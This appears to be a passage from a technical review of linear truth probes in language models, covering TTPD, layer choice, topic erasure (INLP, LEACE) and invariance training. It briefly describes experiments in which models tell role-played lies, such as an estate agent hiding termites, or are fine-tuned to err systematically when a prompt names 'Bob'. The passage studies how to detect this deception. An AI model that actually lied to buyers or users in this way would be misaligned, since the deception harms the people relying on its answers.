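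The methods differ more on role-played lies. Bürger and colleagues took 26 scenarios from earlier work, each in two versions, with and without an incentive to lie. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about pests. The model gave four replies to each version, 208 in total, and the first author sorted them by hand. The accuracies in the table cover only the 104 clear cases, 49 lies and 55 truthful replies. On a further 18 lies that were ambiguous, TTPD was 59% accurate and logistic regression was 68% accurate.

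A probe could do well on this test by detecting the incentive to lie, because the model mostly lied when it had one and was honest otherwise. Honest replies given despite an incentive would show whether a probe does this, but there were only six. TTPD classified them with 82% accuracy and the difference-in-means method with 100%. This is some evidence against that explanation, but six replies are far too few to rule it out.

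### Balanced data or a better subspace?

TTPD trains on data balanced between affirmative and negated statements, and fits $t_G$ and $t_P$ as separate directions. Most of the improvement on negations comes from the balanced data. In one experiment, Bürger and colleagues left out $t_P$ and fitted a single truth direction. The direction trained on affirmative city statements transferred to affirmative scientific facts but not to negated statements. When they added negated statements to the training data, it transferred to both.

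Marks and Tegmark had already found that training on statements together with their opposites improves transfer. It was unsurprising that probes whose training data included city statements with "not" did better on negated translations. But adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones in the training data also improved transfer, though neither dataset contains "not". Training on both halves seems to cancel any cue that reverses between them.

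With balanced data, $t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N)$ is half the difference in means over the whole training set, so TTPD and the difference in means start from practically the same direction. TTPD also uses the polarity coordinate $v$ to adjust the threshold. This adjustment, rather than a better truth direction, probably accounts for most of the 1.7-point gap on unseen topics and the 3.3-point gap on role-played lies (about three replies out of 104).

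The larger gap between TTPD and logistic regression, on role-played lies, comes from the direction each method learns. Lies and truthful replies separated with an AUROC of about 1.00 along $t_G$ but only 0.86 along the direction from logistic regression. Both methods used the same data, so data balance cannot explain the difference. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression does worse because it learns its direction and threshold together. Its tendency to tilt away from unrelated features in the training data may also contribute. Either way, the simple difference in means avoids the problem without using a two-dimensional subspace.

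Fitting $t_P$ explicitly is more useful when the data are unbalanced. If 90% of the training statements are affirmative, the difference in means is proportional to $t_G + 0.8\,t_P$. When the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, this direction separates true from false negated statements by only a ninth as much as it separates true from false affirmative ones. The least-squares fit with both terms still recovers $t_G$. Later procedures for separating general from domain-specific directions use the same idea, with domains in place of polarity.

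Few outside groups have tested TTPD. Bao and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B and found that its outputs and calibration resembled those of difference in means on several test sets, as expected from the formulas. They left TTPD out of their main comparison because of this similarity and because they expected affirmative and general truth directions to converge in more capable models.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested TTPD on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The task was to classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements were about invented entities, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. TTPD transferred poorly between statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions, and it often labelled the invented statements true or false. This is a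 hard test for a method with only two classes, even with the procedure Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added to let it abstain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added each probe's direction to the activation just before the last part of a statement, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. TTPD's standardised effect was 0.411, compared with 0.155 for the difference in means. This gap is surprising because the formulas above imply that the two methods share a direction when the data are balanced. They conclude that TTPD's direction influences the model's output but captures a noisy signal that does not generalise.

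### How the directions change between layers

Bürger and colleagues used "universal" to mean that the same two-dimensional structure appears in different models. They found it in LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B, but they analysed only one layer of each model, the one with the widest separation between true and false statements.

Poulis and colleagues repeated the decomposition at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used in the closely related LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was declining.

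These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of the vectors, so the formula for negated statements predicts that an affirmative probe will rank negated statements in reverse in early layers, be near chance where the shares are equal, and transfer in later layers. This fits the AUROC near 0 that Poulis and colleagues measured on negated city statements in layers 4 to 10, and the recovery in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions of city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

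Early probes are better described as tracking whether the city and country belong together. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but polarity is constant in a training set of affirmative statements, so it cannot help a probe classify them. The effect of "not" on a statement's truth shows up later.

This undermines the claim that truth has two dimensions throughout the model, since layer 12 seems to be a transition point. The evidence for $t_G$ is stronger. At least for simple facts, $t_G$ becomes more prominent as $t_P$ fades, and the directions learned in late layers resemble one another more than those learned in early layers.

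### Other tasks and instructions

The evidence for one general direction is weaker beyond simple facts. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks from city facts and arithmetic, varying the number of steps needed to check a statement. Probes worked from early or middle layers on single facts, negations and conjunctions of two facts, but only from later layers on arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation ("37 + 15 = 52") transferred to the simple factual tasks with an average AUROC of 0.96. This is good evidence for the shared-feature explanation, because the equations and factual sentences have little in common. Transfer from equations with two operations was weak.

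The clearest failure was on counting. Statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, require the model to keep a tally. With only two cities, comparing the facts is enough. On the five-city task, a probe trained on that task reached an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on the two-city version reached 0.57. Some information about truth was therefore linearly available in the activations, but not along the direction that worked for the easier task. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities. Equations with three operations are less informative because even a probe trained on them did badly, possibly only because the model had not computed the answers.

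Instructions also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular to those learned without instructions, and probes trained without instructions lost much of their accuracy at some layers. Yet the instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to these tasks. The average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-operation equations, and reached 0.96 for those trained on two operations. In the two Gemma models they tested, the instructions instead improved transfer from the counting tasks.

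The instructions may have produced the gain without making truth itself easier to find. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions were again close to those from bare statements. An activation recorded at "Answer:" comes just before the model's reply, so a probe may pick up that reply. Probes for facts and arithmetic could then transfer because both tasks call for the same words, such as "yes" and "no". The experiments do not test this.

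### Choosing the layer

Researchers commonly choose a layer by the ratio of the variance between true and false statements to the variance within each group, but this ratio does not separate a general truth direction from other cues. In an affirmative dataset, the variance between the groups grows with $\lVert t_G + t_P\rVert^2$, plus whatever the topic's own cue contributes, so a layer can have a high ratio mainly because $t_P$ is strong. It would be safer to choose the layer by AUROC on domains left out of the fit, including negated statements, and to report results on domains used for neither step.

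How much a method can gain by removing variance also depends on the layer. Removing $t_P$ helps a great deal in layers where it is as strong as $t_G$, but in later layers a probe trained on affirmative statements already transfers to negations, so there is little left to remove. Researchers should therefore compare a method that looks good at layer 12 with an ordinary probe at that probe's best layer. Otherwise, the improvement may be one that an ordinary probe could match a few layers later.

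No single layer suits every task. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on one-operation equations has an AUROC of only about 0.65 on equations of the same kind. A researcher looking for a direction common to facts and arithmetic at that layer would probably find little, whatever variance they removed. At layer 25, however, the same kind of probe transfers well to facts.

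## Erasing topic and dataset identity by linear projection

To centre a new dataset, a researcher needs its mean activation, which a single statement cannot provide. Concept erasure does not need this mean. The researcher fits one transformation on the training data so that a given class of classifier can no longer predict a chosen label, then applies it to every activation. Most of these methods come from fairness research, where the label is usually gender or race. For a truth probe, the label would be the topic or the dataset.

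### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). One use they had in mind was a classifier that judges how formal a text is without regard to its topic. For two datasets, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to tell the datasets apart, and call its vector $w$.
2. Remove the component along $w$ from every activation:

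$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until a new probe does no better than always guessing the larger dataset.

With more than two datasets, the classifier has one vector per dataset, and step 2 removes the subspace they span. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each carry some information about the label. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%.

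INLP can remove truth along with dataset identity, as it does for the two datasets from the centring example, where the first entry depends only on topic and the second only on truth. Without noise, the probe that separates A from B by the widest margin has the direction (1, 0), so the first round deletes the first entry and leaves only truth. But 90% of the statements in A are true, compared with 10% in B, so a probe can still predict a statement's dataset from its truth with 90% accuracy. INLP therefore projects out truth as well, and nothing remains. If half the statements in each dataset were true, INLP would stop after the first round with the truth signal intact.

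Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a refinement that would help here. In each round, they train the classifier on examples from only one class of the main task, which for a truth probe would be only true statements or only false ones. When all the statements are true, truth can't be used to predict the dataset, so INLP would stop after the first round even with the 90/10 split. The refinement needs truth labels during fitting but not afterwards.

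### Equal means and LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a label is linearly unpredictable exactly when all its classes have the same mean activation. "Linearly unpredictable" means that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises.

A linear probe's average score on a dataset equals its score at the dataset's mean. With a convex loss, replacing all the scores in a dataset with their average never raises the expected loss. So if every dataset has the same mean, always predicting the score at that mean does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression can beat the constant prediction by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

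Accuracy can still be above chance because this result only concerns losses. Suppose one dataset has the values −1, −1 and 2, and another has 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so logistic regression can't use the values to reduce its loss, but a threshold at zero assigns four of the six values to the correct dataset.

The differences between $K$ dataset means span at most $K-1$ dimensions, so erasing the dataset labels removes at most that many. For the six topics that Bürger and colleagues used, this would be at most 5 of 4,096 dimensions. INLP can remove far more. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

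The simplest way to equalise the means of two datasets is to remove the component of each activation along $\delta$, the difference between the means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They found that one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

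Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) also equalises the means, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean $\bar a$ and whiten the activations, meaning that they are transformed to have a variance of one in every direction and no correlations.
2. In the whitened space, find the part of each activation that lies in the directions correlated with the dataset label.
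3. Undo the whitening on that part and subtract it from the original activation.

In matrix form,

$$r(a) = a - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(a - \bar a),$$

where $W$ whitens, $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and $\Pi$ projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label. For two datasets and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this becomes

$$r(a) = a - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\bar a)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

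LEACE and mean projection both move each activation along $\delta$ so that the dataset means coincide, but they move it by different amounts. Mean projection moves each activation to the nearest point on a plane perpendicular to $\delta$. LEACE uses the correlations between features to choose a better plane, which is usually not perpendicular to $\delta$.

The choice of plane to project onto often makes no difference to a truth probe. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear probe makes identical predictions after any two projections that delete the same directions, provided it is retrained to its optimum without regularisation. They make this point about SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the correlation between the activations and a task label such as truth. On medical images, the AUROC of retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009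 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

### What the projection deletes

If the transformation can depend on the dataset, the smallest change that equalises the dataset means is to shift each dataset as a whole. This is centring, and it keeps every dimension. A projection does not use the dataset label, so it has to remove from every activation the dimensions in which the means differ, along with any truth signal they contain.

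In the example, the dataset means differ by $\delta = (10, 1.6)$. The second entry is there only because A has more true statements. Orthogonal projection removes the following share of the truth vector's squared length:

$$\frac{(t\cdot\delta)^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = \frac{1.6^2}{10^2+1.6^2} \approx 2.5\%$$

The table compares this case with two others. Its AUROCs assume noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both entries. They also apply to LEACE, because both methods leave only one dimension. Before erasure, the direction (0, 1) has an AUROC of 0.92 in every row, both within each dataset and overall.

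| Topic offset | True in A / B | $\delta$ | Truth removed | AUROC within each dataset | AUROC, datasets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% / 10% | (10, 1.6) | 2.5% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 90% / 10% | (1, 1.6) | 72% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 50% / 50% | (10, 0) | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the topics are so similar that the means differ mainly because of truth. Erasing the dataset label therefore removes most of the truth vector, even though there is little topic variance to remove.

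In the first row, the projection removes hardly any of the truth vector, but the pooled AUROC falls to 0.67. Along the remaining dimension, true statements in A are at −0.59 and false ones at −2.57, while true statements in B are at 0.99 and false ones at −0.99. Both datasets now average −0.79, as intended. But since A has far more true statements than B, matching the averages requires shifting all of A down. Most true statements come from A and most false ones from B, and these two groups are now only 0.4 apart.

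He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If truth and dataset are associated, a linear score that tracks truth and has the same average in both datasets must either shift between the datasets or separate true from false differently in them. Centring has the same side effect and leaves these two groups 0.4 apart. But the researcher can apply the direction learned from centred data to uncentred data, where the gap is 2.

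He and colleagues measured how much erasing a correlated label reduces a linear probe's performance on 19,237 chest radiographs. The probe detected collapsed lungs, and the erased label was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, close to the 90/10 split in the example. LEACE reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. Comparisons between an image with a tube and one without accounted for 73% of this loss.

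They also tried subtracting the fitted effect of the tube from each image's representation. For a label with two values, this centres each group. After the subtraction, a nonlinear classifier was better at detecting the tube among images with the same diagnosis, and AUROC rose by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the model. This matches the example, where the true statements of A and B start at the same value on the truth axis and centring moves them apart.

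### Damage from a tilted topic probe

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that methods like INLP can damage useful features even under favourable conditions. They assume that the unwanted concept has its own features, separate from those of the main task, and that these features are sufficient to predict the concept perfectly. A probe for the concept therefore does not need the main-task features.

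A maximum-margin probe trained to distinguish the topics of datasets A and B can provably use truth as well, because it depends on the examples closest to its boundary. Suppose the statements in A that most resemble B happen to be true, and the statements in B that most resemble A happen to be false. The probe can then widen its margin by tilting towards truth. This can happen even when half the statements in each dataset are true, since only the borderline statements need to be skewed.

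Projecting out a topic direction that is tilted toward truth mixes the two features. Suppose the topic probe has the direction (3, 1) instead of (1, 0). Projection turns the truth vector (0, 1) into (−0.3, 0.9) and topic A's offset from topic B, (10, 0), into (1, −3). The second entry, which depended only on truth before the projection, is now also three units lower for topic A than for topic B. Kumar and colleagues show that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the representation.

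They tested this on synthetic data and on three language tasks, including sentiment analysis. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main task, the more INLP damaged the main-task features, until the classifier was guessing at random. When they started from classifiers that did not use the concept at all, INLP either made these classifiers use it or lowered their accuracy, however weak the correlation.

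The argument does not carry over directly to LEACE, which appeared a year later and uses class means instead of a trained probe. A few skewed borderline statements hardly move the mean of a large dataset. If each dataset is half true, $\delta$ contains no truth signal apart from sampling error, so balancing the data protects the truth signal under LEACE in a way it does not under INLP.

### When topic erasure is safe

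One condition for topic erasure to be safe for a linear truth probe is that every dataset has the same share of true statements, which is easy to check. Otherwise, the differences between the dataset means contain information about truth. The loss is small when topic and truth are only weakly associated. He et al. erased attributes from photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly associated. Comparing images that differed in the erased attribute lowered the AUROC of linear probes by an average of 0.011 to 0.014.

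The truth vector must also have little overlap with the directions in which the topics differ. Balanced data does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with a truth vector of (1, 1), half the statements in each dataset were true, and the datasets differed only in the first entry. Erasing the dataset label deletes that entry and with it half of the truth vector's squared length, so AUROC within each dataset is 0.92, compared with 0.98 after centring. Deleting 5 of 4,096 dimensions would remove only about 0.1% of a random vector's squared length, but there is no reason to assume that truth is randomly oriented relative to topic. Researchers can measure the overlap by comparing the difference in means between true and false statements within each dataset before and after projection.

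Finally, LEACE needs enough data, because it equalises the means exactly only on the statements used to fit it. On new statements, the remaining squared error grows with the ratio of dimensions to statements, as He and colleagues show. The six topics of Bürger and colleagues contain 3,167 affirmative statements, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-3.1-8B activation. An eraser fitted on these statements would probably leave some topic information in new ones, even those from the same six topics.

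If the datasets are unbalanced, a researcher can fit the eraser separately within the true and the false statements. He et al. call their version of this task-conditional LEACE. It makes the dataset means equal among true statements and among false ones. In the 90/10 example, the dataset means differ by (10, 0) in both groups, so the eraser leaves the truth vector unchanged. On the chest radiographs, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.865 with this method, compared with 0.731 after ordinary LEACE. The advantage appeared only where the task and the erased label were strongly associated, and a planned test over all 85 pairs of facial attributes was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

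In the additive model, task-conditional erasure makes the truth vector $t + f_d$ the same in every training domain, which topic erasure does not. True statements in domain $d$ average $m_d + t + f_d$ and false ones $m_d - t - f_d$. To equalise the true means across domains, and likewise the false means, the projection has to delete every difference $m_i - m_j$ and $f_i - f_j$, which takes up to $2(K-1)$ dimensions in total.

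This agreement does not show that $t$ exists. If $t$ is zero and the vectors $f_d$ are perpendicular and equally long, the projection leaves their average, which also works in every training domain. Ordinary topic erasure on balanced data gives even less evidence about $t$, because it targets the offsets $m_d$ and removes $f_d$ only where the two overlap.

### The nearest measurements

A limited search found no published experiment that erases topic labels from a language model's activations and then trains a truth probe on the result. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses LEACE to erase truth labels, one domain at a time, rather than topic labels. The closest measurements come from document search and brain recordings.

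Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to document embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. They pooled newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress and executive orders, and grouped them with k-means clustering. The clusters partly reflected the source of a text instead of its policy area. After they erased the source, the clusters matched the 21 policy areas better for all ten embedding models and every combination of sources. Purity, the share of texts that belong to the main policy area of their cluster, rose by 0.001 to 0.192. Erasing the language of the texts had a larger effect. In one search for matching documents in another language, it raised the share of searches that ranked the correct document first from 18% to 83%.

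This shows that LEACE can remove a dominant nuisance variable without destroying the content. A truth probe would probably gain less, because a probe trained on truth labels can already learn to ignore much of the topic, whereas clustering and similarity search use no labels and so are dominated by whatever varies most. Performance on unrelated benchmarks did not drop, but Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same collections they tested it on, so the experiment does not show that erasing known sources helps with an unfamiliar one. A projection fitted on cities and animals removes a new topic's offset only to the extent that the offset lies in the deleted dimensions. Fan and colleagues add that erasure can distort content that correlates with the source.

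*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, by Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), is closer to the problem of truth probes, because it measures how well a classifier predicts a label after group identity is erased. They studied three models trained on EEG, recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The models' internal representations strongly reflected which person a recording came from. Two of the datasets included recordings of each person in both conditions, for example at rest and while doing mental arithmetic. In these datasets, erasing the person's identity with LEACE improved prediction of the condition by 6 to 12 percentage points.

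In two other datasets, the label was a trait such as Alzheimer's disease, which is the same in all of a person's recordings (with a few exceptions in one dataset). Erasing identity cannot help here because it gives every person the same mean activation. The patient and healthy control groups then also have equal means, so by the equal-means result no linear probe can tell them apart on the data used for fitting. Truth datasets have the same problem if one contains only honest replies and another only lies. Erasing the dataset label then removes all linear information about truth, including any shared truth vector.

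### Nonlinear traces of topic

Linear erasure does not hide a label from nonlinear classifiers. If one dataset has the values −3 and 3 and another has −1 and 1, both means are zero, but a value's magnitude still identifies its dataset. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same word vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

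LEACE leaves even more label information behind. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks to recover labels before and after LEACE. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Erased label | Random guessing | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Dialect, as a proxy for race | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.5 |
| Short biographies | Gender | 53.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
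| Word vectors | Gender | 50.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 |

Nonlinear erasers can remove more, but they often also remove much of the information worth keeping. Saillenfest and Lemberger developed one that searches for a projection after which the groups have the same distribution, not just the same mean. On the biographies, it reduced the accuracy of recovering gender to 54.1%, but the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell from 80.0% to 54.1%, because only 50 of the 768 dimensions were left. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off on the same kind of data. Three types of nonlinear classifier recovered gender with at most 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority, while accuracy on profession stayed between 73.3% and 75.4%. These results cover only the classifiers tested. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding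 a label from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation is intractable in general.

The nonlinear traces matter less for a linear truth probe. It cannot use them to give one training topic a higher average score than another, although its scores may still be more spread out in some topics. A nonlinear probe, such as the neural network of Azaria and Mitchell, can infer the topic from the traces and apply a different cue to each, such as $f_{\text{cities}}$ to statements about cities and $f_{\text{animals}}$ to statements about animals. It could therefore be accurate on every training topic even if a linear classifier can no longer detect the topic and the model has no shared representation of truth.

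## Training probes to be invariant across datasets, wordings and styles

Invariance training constrains a probe to score statements the same way regardless of their dataset, wording or style. It leaves the activations unchanged, whereas erasure edits them before the probe is trained. The weakest constraint is to train on many datasets at once. Stronger ones add a penalty to the training loss when the probe behaves differently across datasets or across paraphrases of a statement.

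### Pooling many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes in LLaMA2-7b-chat on right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They tested these probes on eight other datasets, which covered trivia, science exams, news summaries and story endings. They then trained new probes on a much larger collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50.

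| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 | 63.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54.4 | 50.7 | 63.3 |
| 41 datasets | The same eight | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| 41 datasets and others similar to the test set | The same eight | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| All of these and the test set's own training data | The same eight | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 |

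The last column varies between rows because the prompts contained different worked examples.

The full collection had 49 datasets in 17 groups, which Liu and colleagues call tasks. The 41 training datasets came from 14 tasks and the eight test datasets from the other three, so the third row measures transfer to new kinds of task as well as new topics. To build the probes' input, Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), kept the best one or two heads for each validation dataset, and joined their outputs into one vector. Probes trained on the residual stream instead were at least 3 points less accurate.

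Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. The additive model predicts this because extra examples reduce only the noise $e$, while extra datasets also average out the cues $f_d$. If 41 cues are perpendicular and equally long, their average is $1/\sqrt{41}$, or about 16%, as long as a single cue, while the shared vector $t$ keeps its full length. However, pooled training can also succeed without any $t$ if one of the cues happens to work on the test data, and a larger collection is more likely to include such a cue.

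One such cue may be the way Liu and colleagues made their false answers. They used GPT-4 to write them for four of the eight test datasets and several training datasets, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising GPT-4's writing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in means averaged 71.5% on the four test datasets whose wrong answers came with the data, compared with 69.4% on the four with GPT-4's answers. The cue may matter more in the last row of the table. When the training data included XSum, a summarisation dataset with false summaries by GPT-4, the accuracy of logistic regression on XSum rose from 65.6% to 90.2%. The difference in means, which has less freedom to fit a single dataset, gained far less on average from training on data from the test datasets.

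Liu and colleagues interpret their results as support for a universal truth direction. Accuracy on new tasks was similar or better in two other models. With the difference in means, it was 77.1% in Mistral-7b and 73.9% in LLaMA2-13b-chat, although asking LLaMA2-13b-chat itself was already 72.7% accurate. Fine-tuning all the weights of LLaMA2-7b-chat on the same 41 datasets reached 77.7%. An accuracy of about 70% is well above chance, but the shared feature could still be weak, or present in only some of the datasets.

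### Penalising differences between paraphrases

A probe trained on pooled data may give different truth scores to two sentences with the same meaning. The research group EleutherAI tried to prevent this with VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The project began in 2023 as a follow-up to contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction using pairs of opposite statements.

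VINC-S needs several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. Let $X_i^{+}$ hold the activations for all paraphrases of statement $i$, and $X_i^{-}$ those for its negation. Averaging over the paraphrases gives one centroid for the statement and one for the negation; $\bar X^{+}$ and $\bar X^{-}$ collect these centroids for the whole dataset. The method then looks for the unit vector $w$ that maximises

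$$w^{\top} A\, w, \qquad A = \alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}},$$

where the researcher chooses the four non-negative weights.

| Term | Matrix | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | $\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{+}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{-})$ | Scores that differ widely between statements |
| Invariance | $-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i [\mathrm{Cov}(X_i^{+}) + \mathrm{Cov}(X_i^{-})]$ | Similar scores for paraphrases of one statement |
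| Negative covariance | $-\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{+}, \bar X^{-}) - \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^{-}, \bar X^{+})$ | A low score for the negation when the statement scores high |
| Supervision | Covariance of the two class means | A large gap between labelled true and false statements |

Because $A$ is symmetric, the solution is its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Unlike contrast-consistent search, the method therefore needs no iterative training or random starting point. With only the supervision term, $w$ is the difference in means, and with only the variance and negative covariance terms, weighted equally, $w$ is the first principal component of the differences between the centroids. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the method needs a few labelled examples to determine which direction is "true".

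EleutherAI tested the method on twelve models, each fine-tuned to answer one kind of question correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means and 0.611 for the principal component. The variance term helped, the negative covariance term hurt performance, and paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". EleutherAI called the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful".

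EleutherAI's procedure may have left little variation from wording for the invariance term to remove. Before training, they used LEACE to erase linear information about which template had produced each paraphrase, and at test time they averaged each statement's score over all its paraphrases. The activations also came from a token position that the fine-tuning had not covered, which could have weakened every method. But even a successful paraphrase penalty would not affect $f_d$. All paraphrases of "Paris is in France" share whatever cue correlates with truth in city statements, so a probe can rely on that cue and still score them identically.

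### Three objectives for invariance across domains

A penalty can only act on $f_d$ if it compares domains. Three general-purpose objectives compare domains, and any of them could be used to train a linear truth probe. Let $R_d(w)$ be the average loss of the probe $w$ in domain $d$. Pooled training minimises the sum of $R_d(w)$ over all domains.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in the worst domain instead:

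$$\min_w \max_d R_d(w)$$

A probe can no longer make up for failure in a small or difficult domain by doing very well in the others.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) asks for one classifier that is optimal in every domain at once. In practice, it adds a penalty on how much each domain's loss would change if the probe's scores were multiplied by a factor $c$ slightly different from 1:

$$\min_w \sum_d R_d(w) + \lambda \sum_d \left(\left.\frac{\partial R_d(c\,w)}{\partial c}\right|_{c=1}\right)^{2}$$

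If a cue is stronger in one domain than in another, a probe that relies on it usually needs a different scale in each domain, so the penalty is positive.

Domain-adversarial training uses three components: a feature extractor $g$, a truth classifier $h$ that works on the features, and a domain classifier $q$ that tries to identify the domain from the same features. With $L$ as the loss of the domain classifier,

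$$\min_{g,\,h}\, \max_{q}\; \sum_d R_d(h \circ g) - \lambda\, L(q \circ g).$$

The domain classifier is trained to lower $L$, while the extractor is trained to raise it. The usual implementation multiplies the gradient from the domain classifier by a negative constant before it reaches the extractor. *LLM-DetectAIve* (2024), a tool for recognising machine-written text, used this method to train a detector that did not need a text's domain label. The detector performed better than the same model with ordinary fine-tuning.

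A small example shows how the objectives differ. It has two training domains of equal size, each with half true and half false statements. The noise has standard deviation 1 in both entries, and there are no offsets. The shared truth vector is (1, 0). The second entry is a cue with strength 2 in the first domain and 1 in the second, so the truth vectors in the two domains are (1, 2) and (1, 1). The loss is the squared difference between the score and the label $y$, and for IRM the penalty must be exactly zero. The table gives the direction each objective finds and its AUROC, including in two new domains, one where the cue is absent and one where it has strength −2.

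| Objective | Direction | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Cue absent | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | (5, 6) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Group DRO | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| IRM, first solution | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| IRM, second solution | (−1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Group DRO concentrates on the second domain, where the cue is weaker, so it relies on the cue a little less than pooled training does. But it still gives the cue as much weight as the truth, because the cue helps even in the worst training domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a more extreme case. One classifier has errors of 1% and 4% in two training domains but 49% in a new one, where a variable it depends on has become random. Another has errors of 3%, 5% and 4% in the same domains. Choosing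 the classifier with the lowest worst-domain training error selects the first, at 4% against 5%. A single domain with wrong labels, or one where the model has not computed the answer, can also distort the whole fit, because group DRO minimizes the highest domain loss and that domain's loss may be the highest.

IRM has one solution that ignores the cue, as intended, and another that gives the truth a negative weight. Both have zero penalty and the same summed loss, so the objective doesn't favour the intended one. A third training domain with a different cue strength would rule out the second solution. But each additional independent cue requires more domains, and a truth probe may have to ignore many cues.

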